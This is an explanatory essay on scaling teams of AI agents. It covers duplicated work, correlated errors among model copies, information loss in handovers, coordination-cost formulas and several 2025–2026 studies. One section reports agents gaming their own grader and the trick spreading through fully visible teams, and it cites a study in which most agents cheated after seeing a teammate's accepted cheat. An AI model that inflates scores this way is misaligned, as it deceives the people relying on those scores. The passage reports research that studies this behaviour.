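Independent attempts can also waste effort by repeating each other's work. In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained small models to find the exit of a branching maze with 27 possible end rooms. Each agent explored its own copy of the maze, and the team succeeded as soon as one agent reached the exit. Agents that could send messages learned to claim different branches and report dead ends, and they duplicated each other's exploration nearly 50% less than agents that couldn't.

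Communication raised the success rate moderately, by at most 9.4 percentage points over the same number of independent agents. Four communicating agents did nearly as well as six independent ones, and six communicating agents did nearly as well as eight independent ones. The gain shrank in the largest teams because, with enough independent agents, one nearly always found the exit anyway. Jha and colleagues trained each kind of team only once, so the exact numbers could change if the training were repeated.

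Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a larger comparison. Anthropic asked 45 agents, all running its model Claude Mythos Preview, to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents had identical instructions, separate machines and a shared forum, and they reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent then decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. Anthropic compared this group with agents that searched different sections of the code without communicating.

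| | Communicating team | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |

The team appears about three times as efficient as the independent agents, but it searched a larger area. Anthropic had told the independent agents to look only in each project's core code, while the team could look wherever it expected to find the most flaws. Roughly half of the team's 266 flaws were outside the core code. Counting only flaws in the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. The totals roughly agree with this. The team found about 133 core-code flaws using 27 million tokens, or 4.9 per million, compared with 3.2 for the independent agents, and it used some of its tokens to search elsewhere.

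It makes sense that communication added little within the core code. One agent missing a flaw doesn't spoil another's search, and Anthropic had already prevented much of the possible duplication by assigning the independent agents to different sections. The team's agents built tools and specialized in different kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects such coordination to work better in future. But the experiment changed both communication and the freedom to choose where to search. A group of independent agents that could search all of the code would have shown how much each change contributed.

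The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, and Anthropic calls them largely complementary. Much of the difference comes from the independent agents searching only the core code, so they could not find flaws elsewhere. The team found 12 of the independent agents' 21 flaws but missed the other nine, even though it found about 133 flaws in the core code, so there were probably many more to find.

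Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch, mark and release some, then see what share of a second catch has marks. If the team found 12 of the independent agents' 21 flaws, or 57%, it may have found about the same share of all the flaws such searches could find in the core code. The total would then be about 230, of which the two methods together found about 142. This estimate is rough because it assumes that flaws found by one method were no more likely than the rest to be found by the second. If some flaws are easy for any copy of the model to spot and others are hard, the real total is higher.

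## When copies make the same choices

Copies of a model tend to easily spot the same flaws. They also tend to make the same choices, even when nothing in the task favors one option over another.

In November 2026, a small independent website asked forty copies of a Claude model, each with a fresh context, for a number from 1 to 100. Artificial Wasteland's *The Same Dice* reports that all forty answered 37. The experimenters then asked for a number that few of the other copies would give. Most copies looked for something random to base their answer on and found a session identifier, a string of characters in their context. Eighteen of the forty derived the number 60 from it, because they all had the same identifier.

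### Why copies choose alike

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Copies can therefore give different answers, but they draw from the same distribution as long as their contexts match.

Suppose a model facing a certain problem tries one approach 60% of the time, a second 20%, a third 10%, and two others 5% each. Ten copies choosing separately will try 3.3 of the five approaches on average, and about six copies will try the first. If the approach that works is one of the two rare ones, there is a 60% chance that no copy tries it. A team would need almost 700 copies to have an even chance of trying an approach that each copy picks once in a thousand times.

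In August 2026, Anthropic reported several cases of copies making the same choices. When 30 agents began building a game at the same moment, 18 created a branch (a separate line of changes to the code) called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Another team had instructions to work together while each agent made something impressive. More than half of the agents built either a ray tracer, which draws images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could message one another but still duplicated projects, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

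Copies can also crowd a shared resource. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They set up programs that contacted it 30 times a second, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, since they will have different contexts and won't all be Claude models.

### Shared blind spots and shared errors

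Suppose every copy of a model always fails on the same 30% of a set of problems and solves each of the others half the time. One attempt per problem solves 35% of the set, two solve 52.5% and five solve about 68%, but no number of attempts can solve more than 70%.

Shared errors also limit teams that average their estimates. Let each estimate's error have variance σ², and let the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ. For n copies:

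variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent estimates the copies are worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 copies and a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, the average is about as accurate as the average of 3.3 independent estimates, from 100/(1 + 99 × 0.3). Such a correlation could arise if 30% of the variance came from an error that all copies make, such as forgetting about holidays when they estimate how long a project will take. Averaging cancels much of the remaining error but does not reduce this shared error. If one copy's estimate is typically off by 10 days, the average of 100 copies is typically off by about 5.5 days, compared with about one day for 100 independent estimates.

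| Copies | Worth, if ρ = 0.01 | Worth, if ρ = 0.1 | Worth, if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 10 | 3.3 |

Ten copies with a correlation of 0.1 are worth more than any number of copies with a correlation of 0.3. But the formula applies only to averages. If one success is enough and a checker can recognize it, a hundred correlated attempts may be worth far more than three, because the checker can pick out a single unusual attempt that would barely change an average.

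### Uniform and mixed teams

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, use information theory to explain why extra copies add so little. Let X be a question, Y its right answer, and Z₁ to Zₙ the outputs of n agent calls. The paper's basic bound is:

I(Z₁, …, Zₙ; Y | X) ≤ H(Y | X)

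The right side is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the question, which is two bits for a multiple-choice question with four equally plausible options. The left side is how much the outputs together reduce that uncertainty, so it can't exceed the right side. Each output contributes only the information that earlier outputs didn't contain. If the first agent's answer provides one bit and the second agent repeats the same reasoning, the second contributes nothing.

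This bound is the same for copies and for mixed teams, so it can't explain why one does better than the other. Yang and colleagues also give tighter bounds that add up the most each call could contribute. For a uniform team, such a bound is the number of calls multiplied by the most one call can contribute, so it grows with every call until it reaches H(Y | X). Yang and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that these tighter bounds don't depend on the number of calls.

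The explanation comes instead from another model, which treats the outputs as equivalent to K "effective channels", or sources of information that don't repeat one another. Each channel has a probability α of uncovering any given piece of missing evidence. At most (1 − α)ᴷ of the uncertainty then remains. If α is 0.3, up to 70% remains with one channel, 24% with four and 3% with ten. Sixteen agents that reason in nearly the same way may amount to only one or two channels.

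To test this, Yang and colleagues gave teams of 2 to 16 agents questions from seven benchmarks on subjects including arithmetic, logic, medicine and common sense. The agents ran on three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Some teams had different models, some had different personas ("You are a careful logician"), and some had both. The table gives the results for teams that chose their answer by majority vote. The last column is an estimate of the number of effective channels on ARC, a set of science questions, based on how much the outputs differ in meaning.

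| Team | Agents needed to match 16 uniform agents | Highest accuracy with any number of agents | Estimated channels on ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 16 | 65.5% | 1.20 |
| Different personas | 8 | 66.0% | 1.35 |
| Different models | 4 | 71.5% | 1.25 |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 76.9% | 1.52 |

Two agents with different models and personas scored 67.7%, while sixteen uniform agents scored 65.3%. The results were similar when agents debated for four rounds before answering. Uniform teams stopped improving at about four agents, and mixed teams at about eight.

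The last column is a poor guide to which kind of variety helps. Personas raised the estimated number of channels more than different models did, yet on ARC they raised voting accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for different models. Agents can phrase things differently and still make the same mistake. Yang and colleagues conclude that the useful kind of variety is variety among correct lines of reasoning.

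The comparison also favors mixed teams, because the uniform score averages the results of teams of each of the three models. It doesn't show that two mixed agents can beat sixteen copies of the best model. *AWX*, a system that combines mostly larger models, provides some evidence that mixing still matters for larger models, though not on every task. According to *Redefining the Pareto Frontier with AWX* (2026), removing the mixture lowered the score by 20.7 percentage points on labeling photographs and 5.7 on a broad test of knowledge, but by only 0.3 on school mathematics, where the full system scored 97.3%.

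### When every agent can see every score

Agents that start out differently can become alike by copying one another. Bakker (2026), in *Full Visibility Makes Agent Swarms Converge Prematurely*, gave teams of 32 coding agents a hard optimization problem in which better programs earned higher scores. The teams differed only in how many other agents' attempts and scores each agent could see. In some teams, each agent could see those of all the others, and in the rest, only those of three or six others.

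With full visibility, agents copied the best program they could see. More than half the team came to work on descendants of a single program, about twice as fast as in a sparse network. The winning program was only slightly ahead of its rivals when the team committed to it, so small early differences may have decided the outcome. For example, if one approach scores 100 after an hour but can never exceed 120, and another scores 98 but could eventually reach 150, a team that always copies the leader will abandon the better approach. In a sparse network, many agents don't see the leader and keep working on their current programs.

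Bakker measured real progress with held-out tests, which the agents couldn't see. The fully visible teams stalled on these tests, and from then on the sparse teams gained 5 to 16 times as much. The ratio is large partly because the stalled teams gained very little.

Agents could also run their own grader, and some found ways to raise its score without improving their programs. In all four fully visible runs, nearly every agent soon copied the trick, and more than 90% of the late gains vanished on the held-out tests. Sparse networks stopped these tricks from spreading in 12 of 13 runs. Shortcuts can thus spread between agents as good ideas do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (November 2026) found that 94% of agents that rarely cheated alone cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. But shortcuts don't always spread. In *Do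 AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Claude Code on it 200 times, and no run copied it.

Bakker ran each condition only three or four times because each run used about 32 million output tokens, so the exact ratios could easily change with more runs. The result about tricks is more reliable, because a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time if visibility made no difference and the 17 runs were independent. Teams also converged early when Bakker prevented the agents from gaming the grader, and a smaller set of runs with another model and another problem showed the same pattern.

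*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) recounts earlier research on human groups. Lazer and Friedman simulated groups searching for good solutions to complex problems and argued that less connected groups can do better because they keep a wider variety of solutions. Barkoczi and Galesic later found that the effect depends on how members learn from one another. A group that copies its best-performing member may need a different pattern of connections from one that follows the majority.

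Cutting links between agents doesn't always preserve much variety, however. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), the spread of opinion among 25 agents shrank by 86% over ten rounds when every agent could see all the others. In two sparser networks, it shrank by 70% and 82%. When agents reconsidered their opinions alone, it shrank by 44%, nearly all of it in the second round, so communication caused only part of the loss.

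### One record or many inventions

Seeing others' work can also help agents a great deal. In August 2026, Pal, Wang and Buehler published SwarmWorld, an experiment in which hundreds of initially identical agents build devices in a simulated world and write programs to control them. According to Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), the simulator tests the devices after the agents have gone, under disturbances the agents never saw. Societies that shared a world built a broader and more resilient collection of devices than the best of many isolated searches, but isolated searches remained competitive at producing the single strongest device.

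This makes sense. If a hundred agents copy a good water pump and adapt it to different places, they may all add something to a collection of useful devices, but most of those copies are wasted if the goal is the best possible pump. Agents mostly reused technology they came across in the world rather than technology they heard about in messages. They took on different roles without being told to, and Downes (2026) quotes the paper's description of the mature society as "neither a globally synchronized collective nor a collection of independent agents". The society consisted of neighborhoods with a few links between them, rather like Bakker's sparse networks.

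But communication can also help agents set records. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), four agents shared a directory while trying to write the smallest possible program that recognizes handwritten digits. Their best program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best human solution and 3,160 for the best single-agent result. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team of communicating agents solved as many tasks as a group of independent agents four times its size, and the advantage grew with the size of the team.

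These results are compatible with Bakker's, which compare full visibility with partial visibility rather than with isolation. Each agent in a team of four sees three others, as in Bakker's sparsest network. Some tasks also have breakthroughs that every agent needs before going further, and copying these saves effort without keeping agents from finding better approaches. Park and colleagues warn that independent agents may do better when computing power is limited or progress is hard to measure.

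### Making copies differ

The easiest way to reduce collisions is to give each copy a different source of randomness. In the experiment with numbers, copies with a private random token, a shuffled list or access to a command line spread out about as well as if they had rolled dice. Some random choices still collide, since forty rolls of a hundred-sided die produce only about 33 different numbers on average. Randomness also can't help a copy choose an approach it hasn't thought of.

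If agents claim tasks from a shared list, forty agents can each take a different one. But they have to read the list and keep it up to date, and they can't all start at the same instant. Claims can also do harm when a task needs more than one attempt, because an agent that claims the most promising idea and handles it badly may keep others from trying it. For very large teams, *A Society of Researchers* (2026) proposes that agents compete for computing time, with independent reviewers deciding which projects get it. Writing and reviewing proposals is extra work, though, and reviewers that are copies of the applicants may share their taste.

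A lead agent can instead assign each copy a different starting direction. Suppose two searchers are looking for a hiker lost in one of three valleys, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If both have the same information and go to the most likely valley, they have a 50% chance of finding the hiker. If one goes to the second most likely valley, the chance rises to 80%. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (2026) recommends this arrangement, in which agents pool their evidence but divide up the actions they take. Varying the choices works better when it is based on evidence, since sending the second searcher to a valley at random gives only a 67% chance.

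If agents are given different directions, some must work on ideas that look second best. Someone also has to come up with those directions, and a lead agent running the same model may overlook the same ones as the other agents. Just naming different roles may achieve little. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, telling agents which kinds of team to form made little difference to the result.

Limiting which agents can observe each other takes almost no effort to set up and saves tokens, since agents read less. But a real breakthrough takes longer to reach everyone, and agents far apart in the network may repeat each other's failures. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, let a manager choose which of ten identical agents could observe which others in a series of games. They advise operators to first ask what behavior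 greater visibility would amplify.

None of these methods gives a copy an ability that its model lacks, but adding a different model might. If one model can never solve 30% of the problems, another can never solve 40%, and their failures are unrelated, only 12% are beyond both, so the share the team can solve rises from 70% to 88%. If the second model also fails on every problem the first can't solve, the share stays at 70%. Models trained on much the same text probably fall somewhere in between. A mixed team also replaces some of its best agents with weaker ones, whose wrong answers may win the vote unless the team has a good checker.

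## The cost of sharing what each agent knows

Giving copies different contexts makes them less likely to repeat each other, but then each copy knows things the others don't. To use that knowledge, the team has to move it from one context to another, usually in a message that leaves out nearly everything the sender has read.

Suppose a teacher asks an agent to plan a trip for 60 children. After an hour of conversation and searching, the agent's context holds 40,000 tokens. Among much else, the teacher has mentioned that one child uses a wheelchair. The agent now wants a second agent to find a museum, and the handover goes like this:

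1. The first agent compresses its 40,000 tokens into a message of about 50. It asks for a museum within two hours of the school that can take 60 children on 12 May for under £10 each. It has to judge which facts matter before anyone has looked at a museum, and it leaves out the wheelchair.
2. The second agent reads the message and fills the gaps with ordinary assumptions, such as that all the children can climb stairs.
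3. It looks at a dozen museums and picks one. The museum's website mentions that the lift is out of order until June, which seems irrelevant.
4. It compresses its own work into a reply with the museum's name, price and opening hours.
5. The first agent books the museum.

Neither agent could easily have noticed the problem, because the lift matters only to someone who knows about the wheelchair, and no context contained both facts.

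Information losses compound when work passes through several agents. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), an account of a session with Cognition co-founder Walden Yan, compares this to the game of telephone. If each handover preserved 90% of the relevant facts, five in a row would preserve 59%.

The first agent could instead hand over everything. At the reading speed that Zarov and colleagues assume for their model, 15,000 tokens per second, the second agent could read all 40,000 tokens in under three seconds. No human colleague can catch up on an hour's work that quickly. But the material takes up space in the second agent's context, and each agent added to the team has to read it too. Anthropic notes that for agents, passing on context takes about as many resources as acting on it, whereas human organizations can spend a lot of time in meetings before they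 start work.

Handing work to another agent does the least harm when what that agent was told stays valid while it works, as when copies translate separate customer reviews. But if copies write separate chapters of a detective novel, and the one writing chapter 3 makes the murderer left-handed, chapters 7 and 12 may have to change. Every agent affected by such a decision has to learn of it before writing something that contradicts it. A single agent writing the whole novel would already know and need no messages. Work is therefore hardest to share when it depends on one understanding of the whole that keeps changing.

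### Cognition's case for a single agent

*Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), published by Cognition, which sells a programming agent called Devin, argues that programming is work of this kind. Yan's example is a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. A lead agent asks one agent for the background and another for the bird. The first builds scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. The lead agent then has to combine two pieces that were each built on a misunderstanding of the task.

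Sending both agents the user's original request gives them only some of what they need, because the details usually emerge over a long conversation and from the lead agent's own research. Yan therefore recommends sharing the full record of an agent's work. But if the agents work at the same time, neither can see what the other is doing, so the bird and the background may still have clashing styles. Yan writes that "actions carry implicit decisions", and decisions made separately can conflict. Yan concludes that developers should by default use one agent that does everything in sequence.

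Some experimental evidence supports this view. The computer scientist Diyi Yang, quoted in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they share work in pairs.

A single agent's context also fills up, as Yan acknowledged. He suggested having another model compress the agent's history into its main events and decisions. But that is also a handover, from the agent's earlier steps to its later ones, and Yan calls it hard to get right. Anthropic published the account of its research system the day after Yan's essay, and the programmer Simon Willison considered the agents' separate contexts the key benefit of the design, since each was limited to 200,000 tokens. If four agents each read 150,000 tokens and return 2,000, the lead agent takes in 8,000 tokens of results from 600,000 tokens of material. A single agent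 would have to compress its context several times to read as much.

Both designs therefore lose information. A lead agent has to guess what will matter because it writes its instructions before the work begins, whereas a single agent compresses its history afterwards, when it has a better idea of what matters. The single agent's advantage is probably small for searches, where the question rarely changes along the way, and large for designing a program.

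Ten months later, Yan had changed position somewhat. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) reports that Cognition now runs teams of agents that work in practice, usually with one agent making all the changes while others advise it. One adviser reviews the code and finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin proposes, about 58% of them severe.

The review works best when the reviewer gets none of the programming agent's context. The reviewer then has to work out what the code does from the code itself, and it may question an instruction that the programming agent simply followed. Its context is also shorter, and models tend to make worse decisions as their contexts grow. So losing information in a handover can be useful when the purpose is an independent check. Yan also argues that copies share little bias because they have no egos to protect. That seems too optimistic, because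 Iyengar found that AI judges often accept the same wrong answers.

Handovers remained difficult in the other arrangements Yan describes. When a programming agent consulted a stronger model, sending the whole context worked better than sending a selection. Lead agents gave overly detailed orders about code they hadn't read, and wrongly assumed that the agents under them had the same information. Those agents didn't pass discoveries to one another until Cognition worked specifically on this. Yan still regards large groups of agents negotiating freely as "mostly a distraction". Others have used many agents to build a web browser and a compiler, but Yan points out that those projects had a simple test of success, which most software lacks.

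### Channels and Brooks's law

If every agent on a team may need to inform every other, the number of possible channels between pairs is:

channels = n(n − 1)/2

A very large team of agents can't work by having every agent talk to every other, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of agents. Three agents form 3 pairs, ten form 45 and a hundred form 4,950. The roughly 10,000 agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort could have formed about 50 million pairs, but they sent only 2.7 million messages. If each message went to one agent, at least 94% of the pairs never exchanged any.

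Fred Brooks, who managed development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, used this formula in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to help explain why software projects run late. Brooks's law is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". Newcomers have to learn about the project, the people who teach them lose working time, and someone has to divide the remaining work again.

Adding people to a project helps if it happens early enough. Suppose three programmers have six person-weeks of work left and would finish in two weeks. Their manager adds three more, who need two weeks to learn the project and take up half of the original programmers' time while they do. After two weeks, the team has done only three person-weeks. All six then finish the rest in half a week, so the project ends half a week later than it would have without the newcomers. If twelve person-weeks had been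 left, adding the same newcomers would have cut the remaining time from four weeks to three and a half.

Copies of an agent spend less time learning, because they already have the team's skills and read quickly. But they still have to divide the work again and keep one another informed.

### A peak in team size

Amdahl's law never predicts that an extra agent makes a job slower. The Universal Scalability Law, which the performance analyst Neil Gunther developed for computer systems, does:

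speedup = n / (1 + α(n − 1) + βn(n − 1))

Here α measures how much agents wait for things only one of them can use at a time, and β measures how much time goes into keeping each pair of agents consistent. If β is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law with α as the serial fraction.

As an illustration, suppose a job would take one agent 100 hours, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.001. Then five hours of the work can't be divided, and each agent spends 0.1 hours, or six minutes, keeping up with each teammate.

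| Agents | Undivided work (hours) | Divided work (hours) | Keeping up with teammates (hours) | Elapsed time (hours) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 95 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 9.5 | 0.9 | 15.4 | 6.5 |
| 31 | 5 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 11.1 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 5 | 1.0 | 9.9 | 15.9 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 105 | 0.95 |

The speedup peaks near 31 agents, at about 9. A hundred agents do slightly worse than ten, and a thousand are slower than one. The peak comes where another agent would add as much time for keeping up as it saves by sharing the work:

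best team size = √((1 − α)/β)

The best team size increases when agents spend less time communicating. If keeping up with a teammate took 36 seconds instead of six minutes, the best team would have about 97 agents and a speedup of 14. Dividing the team into groups that rarely need to talk to each other could have a similar effect.

Nobody has established typical values of α and β for AI agents. In the programming experiment by Mieczkowski and colleagues (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, November 2026), larger teams that chose their own tasks used more tokens without getting faster, as one would expect near or beyond the team size at which speed peaks.

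### When no team beats one agent

Zarov and colleagues use a more detailed model, which separates the ways a team can lose time. Let p be the share of a job that agents can divide, and let a single agent take one unit of time for the whole job. A team of n agents then takes:

elapsed time = (1 − p) + p / (nφρ) + d

Agents spend a share φ of their time on the task itself and the rest coordinating. A share ρ of the divided work is useful, and ρ falls if agents duplicate or undo each other's work. The delay d comes from coordination that stops all other work, such as waiting for a plan.

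Suppose eight hours of a ten-hour job can be divided among four agents. The agents spend 75% of their time on the task, and 80% of that work is useful, so together they do the useful work of 4 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 2.4 agents. The whole team also waits an hour for instructions. The job takes 2 hours for the part that can't be divided, 3.3 hours for the part that can, and 1 hour of waiting, or 6.3 hours in total.

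In general, a team is faster than one agent only if:

nφρ > p / (p − d)

In the example, the right side is about 1.14, well below 2.4. But if d is at least as large as p, no finite team is faster than one agent. If coordination delayed the ten-hour job by eight hours, the delay and the two undivided hours would add up to ten, even if the team did the divisible part instantly. This is most likely when little of the job is divisible. If only one hour of the ten can be shared, an hour spent on planning and handovers cancels out any gain.

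How much time agents spend coordinating depends on who talks to whom. Suppose each channel takes a fraction c of the time of both agents it connects. If everyone talks to everyone, each agent has n − 1 channels and spends c(n − 1) of its time communicating. If messages follow a reporting tree, there are only n − 1 channels in total, and the average agent spends 2c(n − 1)/n of its time on them. With c = 5%, twenty fully connected agents each spend 95% of their time communicating, so together they do the work of one. In a tree, the average falls to 9.5%, and they do the work of about 18. But if the other nineteen all report to one lead agent, that agent still spends 95% of its time communicating. Zarov and colleagues warn that such a hub can become overloaded.

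Researchers measured coordination in 12,852 runs of long programming and betting tasks, using a model they had trained to work in teams. Coordination took 12% of working time when the lead agent could hire one specialist, 27% with four and 30% with eight. The formula for agents connected in a tree fits these figures well, but the formula for agents all connected to one another fits them worse than a flat line does.

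The teams didn't behave like simple trees, though. Specialists spent only 1–3% of their time dealing with the lead agent, regardless of team size, and in larger teams they spent more time dealing with each other. The comparison between the formulas also depends on counting use of the shared archive as coordination.

More coordination can raise ρ by preventing duplication and catching errors. Teams that could hire two to four specialists did best when they spent 5–15% of their time coordinating, and teams that could hire five to eight did best at 15–20%. Teams of either size did worse than average with almost no coordination or with more than 40%. Zarov and colleagues note that teams may also coordinate more because their problem is harder.

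### Google's controlled comparison

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) at Google and MIT directly tested when coordination helps more than it hurts. They gave a single agent and four kinds of team the same instructions and tools, and aimed to give each the same amount of computing. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the table, a turn is one step of reasoning and response, and the last column averages over all models and tasks.

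| Design | How it works | Average turns | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 7.2 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Three agents work alone, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them | 11.4 | 37.0% |
| Decentralized | Three agents debate until they agree | 26.1 | 47.7% |
| Centralized | A lead agent directs three others and checks their work | 27.7 | 46.3% |
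| Hybrid | A lead agent directs the others, who can also message each other | 44.3 | 45.2% |

On average, teams did about as well as one agent or worse, but the results differed greatly between the six benchmarks. The next table shows the changes relative to the single agent.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% (+81%) | +57% |
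| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% (+9%) | −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% (+6%) | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% (+2%) | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | 51.1% (−2%) | −15% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% (−39%) | −70% |

The finance questions divide naturally because one agent can read regulatory news while a second reads company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. The lead agent then combines their findings. A single agent tended to run out of turns before it had searched widely enough.

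In PlanCraft, an agent makes an object from materials in the game. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the diorite into place and crafting the wall. A centralized team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could see the inventory, so the extra agents contributed only messages. Kim and colleagues argue that, with a fixed budget, these messages leave too little of it for the reasoning each step requires. They rate PlanCraft and Finance-Agent as almost equally complex, so the two probably had opposite results because their steps depend on one another to different degrees.

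The budgets may not have been equal. Kim and colleagues say that every design used about 4,800 tokens per attempt, but they also report that centralized teams had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens as single agents, while solving nearly the same number of tasks. These figures contradict each other. If the teams did use more tokens, some of their gain in finance may have come from the extra tokens, and their losses in planning are more striking because they occurred despite them.

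In the study's often-quoted figures on how errors spread, Kim and colleagues calculate that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams, 7.8-fold in decentralized ones, 5.1-fold in hybrid ones and 4.4-fold in centralized ones, where the lead agent could catch mistakes before combining the results. These figures estimate, from the records of each run, how much extra work failures of coordination caused, not how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Independent teams failed at 63% of tasks and single agents at 53%, or about 1.2 times as many failures. The independent teams also had no vote or checker, so their poor results are weak evidence about repeated attempts in which a checker picks out the successes.

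The claims became more modest as the study grew. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, January 2026) summarized a first version with 180 configurations and four benchmarks. In that version, the formula for predicting performance explained 51% of the variance, and a main finding was that tasks with many tools are difficult to coordinate. The final version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* with 260 configurations and six benchmarks. Its formula explains 37% of the variance, or 41% with a different measure of the models' ability. The finding about tools is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for similarities among results from the same benchmark. The results for finance and planning hardly changed.

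### The 45% threshold

The final title refers to the claim that extra agents stop helping once a single agent can solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Kim and colleagues call this "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", but it has weak support even as a practical rule.

The threshold comes from dividing two coefficients in the formula. The first describes the effect of adding agents, and the second how that effect shrinks as the single agent's score rises. The first is 0.040, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so it may well be zero. If the second is held fixed, the threshold could lie anywhere in a range from 0.3 standard deviations below the average single-agent score to 0.7 above it.

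Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust result, but the statistic they cite for it belongs to a different coefficient. That coefficient shows that teams score higher on tasks where single agents also score higher, as expected. The coefficient that would show teams helping less on those tasks isn't significant by the same strict test (p = 0.105).

Part of the pattern also arises because a team has less room to improve when a single agent already scores high. If a single agent solves 80% of tasks, a team can raise that score by at most a quarter, whereas it could nearly triple a score of 35%. Single agents scored 62.9% on WorkBench, so no team could have matched the 81% gain in finance. But this limit can't explain why teams did so much worse on PlanCraft.

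The best evidence for the threshold is that, in 94% of cases on the two software benchmarks, it correctly predicted whether teams would help. The published scores give this figure, 15 out of 16, if teams count as helping whenever the best of the four kinds of team beats the single agent. That gives teams four chances to win by luck, and each score comes from only 20 tasks. In three of the nine cases below the threshold, the best team won by a single task. If the single agent is compared with the average of the four teams instead, the threshold is right in 13 of 16 cases.

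There are clear exceptions, where teams helped even though single agents scored above the threshold. On the finance questions, OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% alone, just above the threshold, and 79% in centralized teams. On WorkBench, single agents scored 62.9% and decentralized teams scored higher. Whether the work can be divided seems to matter more than how well one agent does it.

The full formula explains 37% of the variance, only slightly more than the 36% explained by a version that uses just the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents. The full formula correctly identified the best design for 87% of the configurations held back for testing. But when Kim and colleagues tried it on three newer models, it wrongly predicted each time that the hybrid team would do best.

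All the main results come from models that are now old, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models can do more alone, which by Kim and colleagues' reasoning makes teams less useful for the same tasks. But people also give newer models harder tasks, on which a single agent may again succeed less than 45% of the time. The budgets were also tiny, and a few thousand tokens of messages matter little in a run that uses millions. When Park and colleagues let agents work for much longer on packing shapes into a small space, four communicating agents scored 0.922, compared with 0.893 for the best of four independent ones.

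### Facts that only one agent knows

In the Google study, teams differed from single agents in several ways at once, including how they divided the work. Anthropic isolated knowledge sharing in August 2026 with a "hidden profile" test, a design that psychologists have long used with groups of people. Four agents discuss a choice between two options, such as job candidates or properties, and then vote. The facts given to all four favor the worse option. Each agent also has facts the others lack, and the better option is clear only when the group combines them.

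Suppose all four agents know three strengths of candidate A and one strength of candidate B. Each agent also knows one strength of B that nobody else knows. Each knows three strengths of A and two of B, but together they know five strengths of B. If everyone starts by saying which candidate looks better, they will all agree on A and may never discover that they are wrong.

Anthropic ran 400 such discussions with each model. Groups of its model Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17–36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could weigh the evidence once it was in one context. Groups of people fail in the same way. They mostly discuss what everyone already knows, and members keep their own facts to themselves or don't insist on them once the group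 seems to agree.

The test deliberately makes the shared facts misleading. This is probably uncommon in real work, so the test overstates how often teams would choose wrongly. A team could reduce the problem by having every agent list its facts before anyone states a preference. That is practical with a few dozen facts but much less so when each agent has read 100,000 tokens.

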